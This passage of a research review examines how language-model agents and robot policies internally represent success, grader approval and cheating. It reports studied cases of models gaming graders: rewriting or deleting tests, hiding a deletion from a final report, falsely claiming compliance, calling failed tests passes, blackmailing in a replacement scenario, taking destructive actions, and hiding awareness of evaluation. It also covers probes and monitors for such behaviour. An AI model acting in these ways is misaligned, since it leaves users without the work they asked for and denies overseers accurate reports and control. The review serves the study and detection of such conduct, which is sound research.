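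They controlled carefully for length. In LIBERO, one of their simulators, an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed attempt runs to the time limit, so a detector that merely counted seconds would be perfect. They therefore cut every attempt at a task to the length of the shortest one. They did not control for difficulty in LIBERO, but two of their other settings happen to do so:

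| Policy and setting | Can a difficulty-only score beat chance on the unfamiliar tasks? | AUROC on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Yes, three tasks pooled | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | Yes, three tasks pooled | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO | Yes, three tasks pooled | 0.73 |
| Copy of π0, SimplerEnv | No, one task at a time | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | No, 30 successes and 30 failures per task | at most 0.64 |

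In SimplerEnv, another simulator, the researchers held out one of four tasks for each robot, so the AUROC on the unfamiliar task is a within-task AUROC. The result, 0.85, is the best in the table and good evidence that the detector found something common to several tasks. This evidence has two limits. The detector scores the whole attempt, including what happens after the spoon has or hasn't landed on the towel, so it may recognise a failure that has already happened. Attempts at the same task also start from different random layouts, some of which must be harder than others.

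On the real arm, successes and failures were equal in number, so the task could not be used to predict the outcome, and the AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was at most 0.64. The researchers attribute this to the 13 real tasks being more varied, with failures that have no common meaning. That fits their plots of the hidden states. In LIBERO, the hidden states from π0-FAST's failures cluster in one region whatever the task, and the model usually fails in the same way, with unstable movements that carry the arm out of the camera's view. Part of the signal shared across tasks may therefore come from this common type of failure.

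Other detectors support this. *ActProbe* (2026), which reads the policy's actions instead of its hidden states, was trained on one policy, GR00T, and applied directly to another, π0.5. The two networks have no hidden states in common, so anything that carries over must be in the movements. *ActProbe* also transferred best from categories with varied movements, such as picking up objects and opening drawers. In *SAFE*'s comparison, a measure of how much the gripper commands varied between repeated samples did slightly better than the trained detector for π0 on unfamiliar LIBERO tasks.

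*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* shows how much task difficulty can contribute to a probe's score in LIBERO. OpenVLA's success rates on ten tasks range from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for placing a book in a caddy. Scoring each attempt by its task's success rate alone would give a pooled AUROC of about 0.70. The study's predictor, which reads the network's first layer and trains on other attempts at the same ten tasks, had an AUROC of 0.68 during the first 80 steps and 0.75 by steps 240 to 319. For six of the ten sparse features most strongly linked to outcomes, the 30 attempts with the strongest activation all came from a single task. Feature 480 is more interesting because its top 30 attempts came from four tasks and 29 of them failed. In the attempts the researchers inspected, it became active when the robot stalled near the object it was meant to pick up.

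Unlike the studies of language-model agents, this study also restored the simulator to earlier moments of each failed attempt and let the robot continue four times from each one, which gives a rough estimate of the value at that point. The researchers could then check whether the predictor raised an alarm before the robot's chances were gone. At one threshold it did so for 55% of failures, but it also raised a false alarm in 25% of successes.

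Timing alone doesn't explain every robot result. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a monitor based on sparse features raised an alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began. A rule that raised an alarm when an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps.

### What a valid test needs

A test for a success signal shared across environments should use one model with fixed weights in at least three dissimilar environments, such as a crafting game, a web shop and a code repository. Researchers would fit a probe on all but one environment and apply it unchanged to the one left out. A second probe, fitted on the left-out environment, would show how much success signal is present there. As with the question sets, the result would count against a shared signal only if the first probe scored near 0.5 while the second scored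 well above it.

The agent should attempt every task many times from an identical start, and the probe should be scored by within-task AUROC at a fixed turn. Subtracting each task's average hidden state before training, as Bulut did, stops the probe from learning which tasks are hard instead of which attempts succeed. The probe should also be compared with baselines that use only the token position, the agent's behaviour, or the latest message from the environment, because anyone reading a message such as "nothing happens" can tell that the attempt is in trouble. Transfer between tasks is also worth reporting, separately from the within-task score. If a probe trained on a crafting game could tell hard shopping tasks from easy ones, that would be evidence of a shared estimate of expected outcome, provided that prompt length didn't explain the result.

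To interpret a score near 0.5, researchers also need to know how far the attempts have diverged. They can find out by copying the environment's state when the probe reads the network, running several continuations from there, and computing the AUROC that a perfect estimate of value would have.

Such a test needs a lot of data. The Laguna experiment had 142 tasks with both successes and failures, and it could reliably detect a within-task AUROC as low as about 0.554. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of such tasks, detecting 0.53 would take about 460 of them. About 41% of the tasks had mixed outcomes in ten attempts, so each environment would need more than 1,100 tasks and 11,000 attempts.

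## Passing the grader and completing the task

Most of the agent probes in the previous section learned from a grader's labels, such as the verdicts of a test suite. If the grader never makes mistakes, its verdict always matches the real result, so the labels can't show which of the two a network represents. If it does make mistakes, an agent can earn a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

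### Four programs and one weak test

Suppose an agent has to write a function that finds any two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The only test uses the list [2, 7, 11] and the target 9, and it accepts only the answer [2, 7].

| Program | Passes the test | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tries every pair, returns the smaller number first | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Always returns [2, 7] | Yes | No |
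| 3. Tries every pair, returns the larger number first | No | Yes |
| 4. Always returns the last two numbers | No | No |

A signal that tracks the grader's approval should score programs 1 and 2 highest, while one that tracks real success should score programs 1 and 3 highest.

The reward in this example depends only on the test, so program 2 has a value of 1 and program 3 has a value of 0. Training on such a reward pushes an agent to predict approval. But a language model starts with a lot of information about what makes code wrong, and working programs usually pass their tests, so an estimate of real success would also predict the reward well. The network could represent approval, real success or both.

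### Three questions about fixed solutions

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how a model assessed both passing the grader and completing the task as it learned to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model, on about 3,200 competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a solution passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes. A complete test suite, which did not affect training, measured whether solutions were correct. The model saw only the problem statements.

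The pass rate on the weak tests rose to 86%, but on the full tests it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Beigi and colleagues count a solution as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the weak tests and below 0.1 on the full tests. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks.

To see what the model was learning, the researchers put together a fixed set of problems, each with a candidate solution. Some solutions were fully correct, some passed the weak tests but only part of the full ones, some were hacks, and some failed the weak tests. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training), they asked the model three questions about every solution:

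- Does it solve the intended task?
- Would a limited evaluator, such as an incomplete test suite, accept it?
- Is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass such an evaluator while failing the task?

The model did not see any test results. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and their labels matched those of human annotators in 92% of the cases checked. The problems and solutions stayed the same, so any change in the scores came from the model.

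The researchers also recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model answered. For each question, they took the difference between the mean hidden states of cases whose answers scored 4 or 5 and cases whose answers scored 0 or 1. They computed these three directions at step 200 and applied them unchanged to the other checkpoints. The table shows the training step at which each signal first passed the researchers' threshold.

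| Signal | In the hidden states | In the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the solution solves the task | 22 | 27 |
| Whether a limited evaluator would accept it | 43 | 47 |
| How it could pass while failing the task | 96 | 103 |

Sustained cheating, which the researchers define as a hack rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began only at about step 164.

The model's description of the hacks also changed. At step 40, its reasoning presented 82% of the hacks in the fixed set as correct solutions. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the output was wrong. In one example from late in training, the model writes that its program does not sort the list but that the tests will accept it. This is the study's best evidence that a model can treat approval and real success as different things.

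About a third of the loopholes the model could describe when asked were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems during training.

### What the scores measure

An answer to the first question gets a 5 if it gives a clear verdict with reasons specific to the problem, whether or not the verdict is right. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the model can tell right solutions from wrong ones, which the question seems to test. For example, "Yes, it returns two numbers that add up to the target" could get a high score as a description of program 2.

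The rise at step 27 therefore means that the model had begun to give clearer verdicts, though not necessarily more accurate ones. At step 40, its reasoning still presented most of the hacks as correct.

The same problem affects the directions. On new cases, they predicted which answers would score at least 4, with AUROCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85 for the three questions. But the first direction separates cases that get a clear verdict from cases that get a vague one or none. That is different from separating good solutions from bad ones, so the direction is not yet a success representation in the sense used here. The second direction has the same weakness, since clearly predicting that the evaluator will reject a program scores as high as clearly predicting that it will accept one.

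The questions also introduce some of the ideas they test for. A model that reads about a "limited evaluator" may start looking for gaps in the tests, even if it didn't while solving the problem. The wording stayed the same throughout training, so this doesn't explain why the answers changed, but it makes it harder to tell what the model represents when it isn't asked these questions.

### Changing the grader

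Beigi and colleagues combined the answers to the three questions into one score, the share of hacks in the fixed set for which all three answers scored at least 4. This score helped predict cheating. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high score reached a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, while those with a hack rate of 15% to 30% but a low score reached only 25%.

The researchers then copied the model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40%, and continued training the copies with different graders. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the copies shifted to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model's answers began to describe that loophole 12 to 17 steps before the model commonly used it.

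Switching a copy of the model to the full tests reduced the hack rate to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When this copy was switched back to the weak tests, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Accurate grading had changed the model's behavior without removing its ability to describe the weak grader. A copy that received random rewards also cheated less, but its combined score fell towards 0.15, the level of an honest model.

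The combined score doesn't determine how much a model cheats, and a model can be good at describing a loophole yet use it less often than another model. In a comparison of models, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest combined score (0.82) but a hack rate of 48%, while the main model scored 0.78 and had a hack rate of 65%.

Finally, the researchers removed the three directions from the hidden states while the model ran. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. The model's accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing a direction for coding success instead cut that accuracy to 44% and reduced the hack rate less.

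This is the closest the study comes to separating two mechanisms, one for doing well under a particular grader and one for writing code that works. But removing the three directions also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the weak tests, and more solutions failed outright. The model may simply have become worse at passing tests of any kind. The main result also comes from removing all three directions together, so we can't tell from it whether the direction for real success and the direction for approval have different effects.

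### Awareness of a grader in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for signs of this kind in much larger models. It uses sparse autoencoders and a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, part of which turns the hidden state at one token into a short text description. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be wrong. Even a correct one shows only that the model associates a concept with its situation, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

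Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives two examples from training. In one, the model used macros although the instructions forbade them, and it added a line to its script claiming that it had not. An interpretability tool described the hidden states on that line as a signal to "potential checkers". In the other, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its final report.

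In the second example, the descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". It is no surprise that the model represented a grader, since the prompt had said that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass. More notably, the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading, even in its argument for deleting the file.

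In the same episode, a sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules became active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects its dictionaries were too small to contain one. It did not test whether the awareness affected the model's behavior in either example.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model in two configurations, included a systematic measurement. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, generated descriptions of their hidden states, and had a Claude model judge whether the transcript showed awareness of a grader that the text did not express. They distinguished two kinds:

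- Nominal awareness only notes that a grader exists.
- Exploitative awareness considers how the grader will interpret the model's actions.

Most of the awareness was nominal. Both kinds were much more common in coding environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk, meaning that a model could more easily exploit the model grading its work. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card, puts the rate of hidden awareness in the high-risk environments at about 24% of training episodes, with 6% exploitative.

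Anthropic checked these results with another method. It built directions by subtracting the hidden state for a prompt such as "The Assistant is writing code:" from that for the same prompt with an added statement that a grader will score the code. Transcripts that the first method had marked as showing awareness also scored higher along these directions. Sparse autoencoders again failed to measure this awareness. Anthropic suggests that the concept may be too complex for its dictionaries or its way of interpreting their features.

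Awareness grew during training in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also found an increase but flagged far fewer episodes. These measurements come from a different version of the model, and Anthropic is not confident that the final version developed in the same way.

Anthropic also steered against the awareness directions to see whether they affected behaviour. The model became less likely to describe minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. The judging models also gave it lower rewards. The content of its solutions seemed mostly unaffected, although Anthropic did not measure this. Awareness was low in ordinary internal use.

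So a representation of the grader can change how a model presents its work. But a model can represent that someone will score its work without representing whether the score will be high. Exploitative awareness comes closer to representing the score, because it involves some idea of what the grader likes, but Anthropic reports how often it occurs, not whether it is stronger in attempts that get high grades.

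### Newer models and better graders

In Anthropic's training, the rate at which models try to cheat has changed less than the rate at which they succeed. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 review of the system card for those two models, Anthropic's models attempted reward hacking at rates of 20% to 28% during training. Mythos 5.1 was at the low end of that range and earned a reward by cheating only 0.06% of the time. The review's author attributes this to graders improving faster than the model.

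Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or had loopholes the model could exploit, and it removed them from later training runs until it could fix them. It also found the model sometimes internally represented that it was in a test without saying so.

As graders improve, approval and real success coincide more often, which makes it harder to tell from training data which of them a signal follows. Attempts at cheating could still help show whether it follows either one. Better graders reject most of these attempts, so a signal for approval or for real success should usually be low during them. A signal that stayed high would match neither quantity well, and might instead track something like the model's confidence in its plan.

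### From coding to other kinds of cheating

Other researchers have looked for directions that represent cheating itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an honest solution fails. The model cheated on 27% of these tasks. It solved 75% of the original versions, which have correct tests.

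The researchers used a judging model to find sentences in which the model commits to a hack and sentences in which it declines one. They computed a direction for each group by comparing its sentences with the rest of the same transcript, then subtracted the "decline" direction from the "hack" direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, partly because both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts. A method similar to the logit lens linked one end of the final direction to words such as "trick" and "disguised", and the other end to the Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct".

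To reduce cheating, Meek and colleagues lowered the hidden state's score along the direction only when it passed a threshold. This reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly impairing the model's ability to solve the original tasks. Adding a vector that they had optimised to make honest replies more likely reduced cheating to 0%, and giving the model a list of principles against reward hacking reduced it to 2%.

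Steering with the coding directions also greatly reduced cheating outside coding. The researchers took 400 requests, none of them about code, each with a stated scoring rule that a model can exploit. They used 91 to choose new thresholds and tested on the other 309. The new thresholds were necessary because the hidden states for these requests had a different distribution, much as Azizian and colleagues found for correctness probes. The directions did not need refitting.

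In another test, the model wrote short stories in which someone asks the main character a question, and answering honestly would have bad consequences for the character. Steering towards hacking made the character lie more often, and steering away from it made the character lie slightly less often. The direction seems to represent something broader than cheating on tests, perhaps dishonesty in general. However, these results come from only one model, and the directions came from a small number of transcripts.

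Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested transfer in the opposite direction by starting outside coding. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. In one pair about shortcuts, a support worker is scored on the number of tickets closed. The first sentence proposes closing them without fixing anything, and the second proposes fixing the underlying problem. They computed the direction for each concept as a difference of means.

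They then trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems in an environment where the models could rewrite the tests. The shortcut score rose as cheating became more common and stayed flat in models that could not change the tests. It separated cheating from honest attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The evaluation direction was much less useful. Its score rose moderately in Phi and hardly changed in Llama.

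Like the maze axis, the shortcut direction existed before reinforcement learning. Directions built from the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those built from the original models. This suggests that training made the models use an existing concept more often and did not create a new representation of their grader.

Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score as a penalty during training, reducing the reward for attempts with above-average shortcut scores. Phi's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of test problems it solved legitimately rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. A version of Phi that never had access to the tests solved 15.2%.

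Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector from sparse autoencoder features in three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, and trained the detector to tell the two copies apart. The detector also worked on copies fine-tuned on a mixture of the two kinds of example, where its F1 against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers was between 0.76 and 0.95.

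This shows that the signs of hacking carry over to models the detector was not trained on. But because the detector learned to tell which fine-tuning a model had received, it may respond to any difference between the two sets of examples, including subject matter and writing style.

### When reading the output is enough

A detector that reads hidden states is most useful when the output doesn't already reveal the cheating. One small experiment tested this with a 500-million-parameter model that learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The grader had a deliberate bug that made it accept one particular wrong answer as well as the right one. The model found the bug only after the experimenter put that wrong answer in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, it stopped calculating and copied the hint.

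A linear probe on the hidden states separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every case, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565.

The experimenter then changed the grader to require written steps, hoping to produce a less visible hack. Instead, the model calculated honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment covers one tiny model on one task, with one run per condition, so it is weak evidence about large agents. In the Claude examples, for instance, the hidden states contained information about the grader that the written reasoning did not.

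Still, the experiment suggests a control that the other studies need. An attempt that rewrites the tests contains code that an honest attempt doesn't, so Wu and Tang's AUROC of 0.97 may partly reflect visible text. Their comparison directions show that an arbitrary direction would not do as well, but a program that searched the output for changes to the tests might.

### Detecting cheating without two success signals

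If a network had one signal for approval and another for real success, a researcher could detect cheating by looking for attempts with high approval and low real success. It is harder to infer the two signals from a working detector, because the network could instead represent cheating directly.

In the example with four programs, let a be 1 if the test accepts the program and c be 1 if the program solves the task. The table compares the difference between a and c with a feature that responds only to tricks, such as copying an answer from a test.

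| Program | a − c | Trick feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Right and accepted | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Wrong and accepted | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Right and rejected | −1 | 0 |
| 4. Wrong and rejected | 0 | 0 |

Both detectors find the cheating program. They differ only on program 3, the working solution that the test rejects.

Beigi and colleagues' fixed set has no category for such solutions, so any solution that fails the weak tests counts as an ordinary failure. Solutions like Program 3 would also be rare in their environment, because a solution that passes the complete tests should usually pass an incomplete version of them.

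Meek and colleagues have the tasks needed for this comparison, because working solutions pass the tests on the original tasks but fail when the tests contradict the specification. If honest solutions scored lower along the hacking direction on the contradictory tasks than on the original ones, the direction would seem to contain a difference between two success signals, one for passing the grader and one for completing the task. If they scored the same, a feature that represents tricks would be the simpler explanation. The researchers would have to read the hidden states after the model has seen the tests but before it runs them, because a failure message would reveal the verdict.

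Researchers could also use all four kinds of program to look for the two signals directly, by applying Lu's method with the test's verdict in place of the model's. They could then apply the approval and real-success directions, without refitting, to an environment with a different kind of grader, such as a web shop that checks the purchase.

They would also need to ask the model whether it thinks each program works, because a direction for real success could again turn out to measure the model's opinion. The most informative cases would be hacks that the model wrongly believes are working solutions, like most of those in the fixed set at step 40. For these, a signal for real success should be low, while a signal for the model's opinion should be high.

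## Steering along success and failure directions

A detector can read a signal that the agent doesn't use, so researchers steer the agent to test whether its behaviour depends on the signal. Cheating is a useful behaviour to test because it often follows failure. After 23 failed attempts at a programming problem, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote that it could not produce a solution and might cheat by calling a forbidden function that returned the answer. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal state that builds up in such attempts, then changed it to see whether the cheating changed too.

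### Stories about tasks going badly

The researchers used no examples of cheating to build the directions, because a direction built from them would probably affect cheating whether or not it had anything to do with failure. Instead, they had three models (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B) write short passages about 50 tasks, including tuning an old piano, getting a soufflé to rise and moving a database. In some passages the work advances, while in others each fix breaks something else and the remaining work keeps growing. The prompt banned emotional language and any summary of how the work was going, so a reader has to infer the progress from the details.

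The researchers called this direction task badness and computed it as the difference in means between the bad and good passages. They then removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues, which are unrelated to how a task is going.

Banning certain words from a story doesn't remove related words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, reproduce much of the evidence that models represent emotion concepts, even when the stories never name the emotion. Stories about failure could have the same problem. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues avoid it with an experiment in which the wording hardly changes. They showed each model a failing test report, then a sentence giving the number of times the fix had failed and the number of seconds the tests had taken. The score rose with the number of failures and levelled off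 at about ten, while raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect.

### Before and after the cheat

Most of the cheating data come from ImpossibleBench, a set of real software bugs whose tests contradict one another. An agent can pass only by editing the tests or writing code that special-cases them, which the instructions forbid, so an honest agent should report the contradiction.

The researchers compared 48 attempts in which Qwen cheated with 48 in which it failed honestly, and expressed the task badness score as a percentage of the hidden state's length. In the cheating attempts, the score rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file. In the honest attempts, it rose by 0.2 points. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed level separated them, because 73% of the honest attempts at some point reached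 the level at which the others cheated.

After the cheat, the score fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable version of the task, even though the software still had its bug. In honest failures, the score stayed at 5.6%. The signal therefore follows the grader's approval, or the model's assessment that the task is over, more closely than real completion.

The pattern was weaker in the other models. Gemma's score also rose before it cheated on ImpossibleBench, though by less. GPT-OSS's score was about as high when it failed honestly as when it cheated.

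### What steering did to Qwen

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues expressed steering strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, so −0.25 means subtracting a vector a quarter as long as the hidden state. On one bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, unsteered Qwen cheated in 97% of attempts. The rate fell to 83% at −0.125, 39% at −0.25, 10% at −0.375 and zero at −0.5. On a second Astropy bug, adding the direction raised the rate from 41% unsteered to 75% at +0.125 and 87% at +0.25.

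At steering strengths between −0.25 and +0.25, Qwen always recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. At −0.25, the attempts that still ended in cheating first edited the tests at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. The other attempts at −0.25 kept submitting honest fixes until they ran out of submissions, which is better than cheating but not the report the task called for. At +0.25, Qwen abandoned honest fixes sooner and wrote more about frustration.

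The agent never cheated at −0.5, but it did not report results honestly. In 13 of 20 attempts at that strength, it repeatedly said that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. In one reply, it took the letter F, which marks a failed test, as confirmation of a pass. Among attempts without cheating, the share of replies that pointed out the contradiction in the tests fell from 99% at −0.25 to 10% at −0.5.

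At −0.25, the researchers also steered the first Astropy task with other directions:

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | About 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task, but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting the nostalgia direction lowered cheating by 14 points, although nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests. Subtracting the impossibility or hard-task direction lowered it barely more, so only desperation and task badness clearly have a larger effect than nostalgia.

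Although the stories avoided feelings, part of the task badness direction overlaps with emotion. The researchers split it into mood, the part within the span of 53 emotion directions, and the task component, which is the remainder. Mood accounts for only 34% of the direction's squared length, but steering with it lowered cheating to 33%, compared with 70% for the task component at the same strength.

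### Desperation and calm in Claude

The comparison with desperation comes from an earlier Anthropic paper, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which built the 171 emotion vectors mentioned in the account of the maze axis and applied them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one coding task, the model had to sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It subsided once the model's code passed the tests with a shortcut that worked only for the test lists.

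Across a set of similar tasks, steering toward "desperate" increased cheating and steering toward "calm" reduced it. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an increase in cheating from 5% to 70%. They also cite a rise in blackmail from 22% to 72% in a test where the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. The blackmail test used an early, unreleased version of the model.

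The model's writing did not reliably reflect its internal state. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" direction, the model cheated more and had outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical.

Unpleasant emotions had different effects. Adding "desperate" made blackmail more common, but so did subtracting "nervous". A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, while a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

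### The studies side by side

The table includes the maze and value axes from the case for one general signal. "Toward failure" means toward punishment, low value or unpleasant emotion.

| Direction | Extracted from | Applied to | Toward failure | Toward success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task badness (Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues) | Stories about tasks, Qwen3.6-27B | Coding tasks with contradictory tests | Drops honest fixes sooner, cheats more | Keeps trying longer, cheats less |
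| "Desperate" and "calm" (Anthropic) | Stories about emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Impossible coding tasks, blackmail test | More cheating and blackmail | Less of both |
| Unpleasant and pleasant emotions (Anthropic) | Emotion vectors, Claude Mythos Preview | Coding sessions about to turn destructive | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions | Less deliberation, more destructive actions |
| Maze axis (Han and colleagues) | Walks through an emoji maze, Qwen3-4B | Questions and requests | Less confidence, more backtracking and refusals | The opposite |
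| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Paragraph guessing game, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics and coding | Less confidence, more backtracking, longer code | The opposite |
| Desperation (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Short accounts of setbacks, Gemma 3 27B | Opportunities to break rules | Same small change as a random direction | Not reported |

Doubt and backtracking appear in both the maze and value studies. Giving up on the honest approach and taking a shortcut appear in both studies of impossible coding tasks. The third row conflicts with both coding studies.

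In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined destructive actions such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked to delete or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut real internal coding sessions off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue each one many times. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model think less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Sessions without steering showed the same pattern, with more activity along pleasant emotions before a destructive action than before a pause to think.

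### More care or more cheating

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the two findings are hard to reconcile if emotions drive the behaviour. Peiris proposes instead that the model represents its situation, such as running out of options or having a clear path and the tools to follow it, and that emotion vectors capture part of this representation because people describe situations in emotional terms. In one episode from the system card, the model had to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris takes this as a sign that the vectors follow changes in the situation.

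The situational reading is close to the view that the vectors carry an estimate of the expected outcome. It would also explain the conflict if a low estimate makes the agent more likely to drop its current plan. In the Mythos sessions, the current plan was destructive, so dropping it helped. On ImpossibleBench, the current plan was to keep fixing the code honestly, and the main alternative that would pass was cheating. In a mathematics problem, the alternative is usually another method, so switching looks like care.

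This account fits most of the table, but nobody has tested it by steering one model along one direction in both kinds of task. It doesn't easily explain Anthropic's blackmail result, where "nervous" and "desperate" had opposite effects although both are unpleasant. The mood result in Qwen also counts against it, because the emotional part of task badness lowered cheating more than the part about the state of the work. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since emotion vectors built from stories also contain some information about the situations in the stories.

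### Similar effects from different directions

If these studies had all found one shared signal, their directions should be related, but two of them appear unrelated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in Qwen3.6-27B and found that its cosine similarity to the task badness direction was 0.00. Each direction also performed near chance on the other's test. The value axis separated good stories from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.46, and task badness scored 0.48 on the value axis's test.

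The rebuilt axis reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on that test, compared with more than 0.95 in the original study, so it may be a poor copy. The result is still direct evidence that one model can represent "this attempt is going badly" in a story and "I have just met the criterion" in a guessing game along separate directions.

The researchers also rebuilt a self-rating axis, which comes from a model's reports about itself. Its cosine similarity to the task badness direction was −0.06, yet it separated the good stories from the bad ones with an AUROC of 0.78. As with the correctness probes, nearly perpendicular directions can share information.

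### Random directions can change behaviour

A steering result needs to be compared with more than one random direction, because any large push may disrupt the model in a way that changes its behaviour, and random directions can differ widely in their effects. In GPT-OSS, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the task badness direction on a programming problem that came with the forbidden answer function. At a strength of −0.10, cheating fell from 18.7% to 4.0%. Of two random directions at the same strength, one left cheating at 18.7% and the other cut it to 0.7%. The second also made the model write three times as much and raised honest solutions to 60%. By the rule the researchers had set in advance, the effect of task badness was therefore not specific to that direction.

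Such side effects also occur in models other than GPT-OSS. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the kinds of events in a model's stories, and a single random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

Random directions can also be a poor control, because a random vector of the same length may leave a model intact when the direction under test damages it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. At the largest strength, a direction for fabrication raised perplexity to 13.85, while six random directions raised it to between 5.67 and 5.85. Matching the amount of disturbance, as Sadeghi and Becker did, is a fairer comparison.

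By this standard, the best evidence in *Breaking Bad* is for Gemma, not Qwen. The researchers chose a random direction along which Gemma's hidden states vary as much as they do along task badness. On one ImpossibleBench task, steering along the random direction made no significant difference, whereas subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 42% to 31% at −0.06 and 20% at −0.12, and adding it at +0.06 raised cheating to 56%. On a second task, where Gemma could open a competitor's finished work, cheating was 35% without steering, 32% after subtraction and 43% after addition, and none of the differences was significant. The second task's instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the file, so the researchers suggest that the direction matters only when the model knows it is cheating, but they didn't test this separately.

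The main steering experiments by Jiang and colleagues lack a random-direction control, so a general disturbance could have produced some of the backtracking and rambling at the low-value end.

### Strength and general ability

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* recommends reporting both the direction of an effect and how it changes with steering strength. The Mythos Preview card shows why. Anthropic steered a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model was searching for credentials it had no right to use. Both adding and subtracting the feature reduced the searching. Subtracting it led the model to do the task by ordinary means, while adding it often led the model to refuse. Researchers who tested only one positive strength could have concluded that the feature prevents unsafe behaviour.

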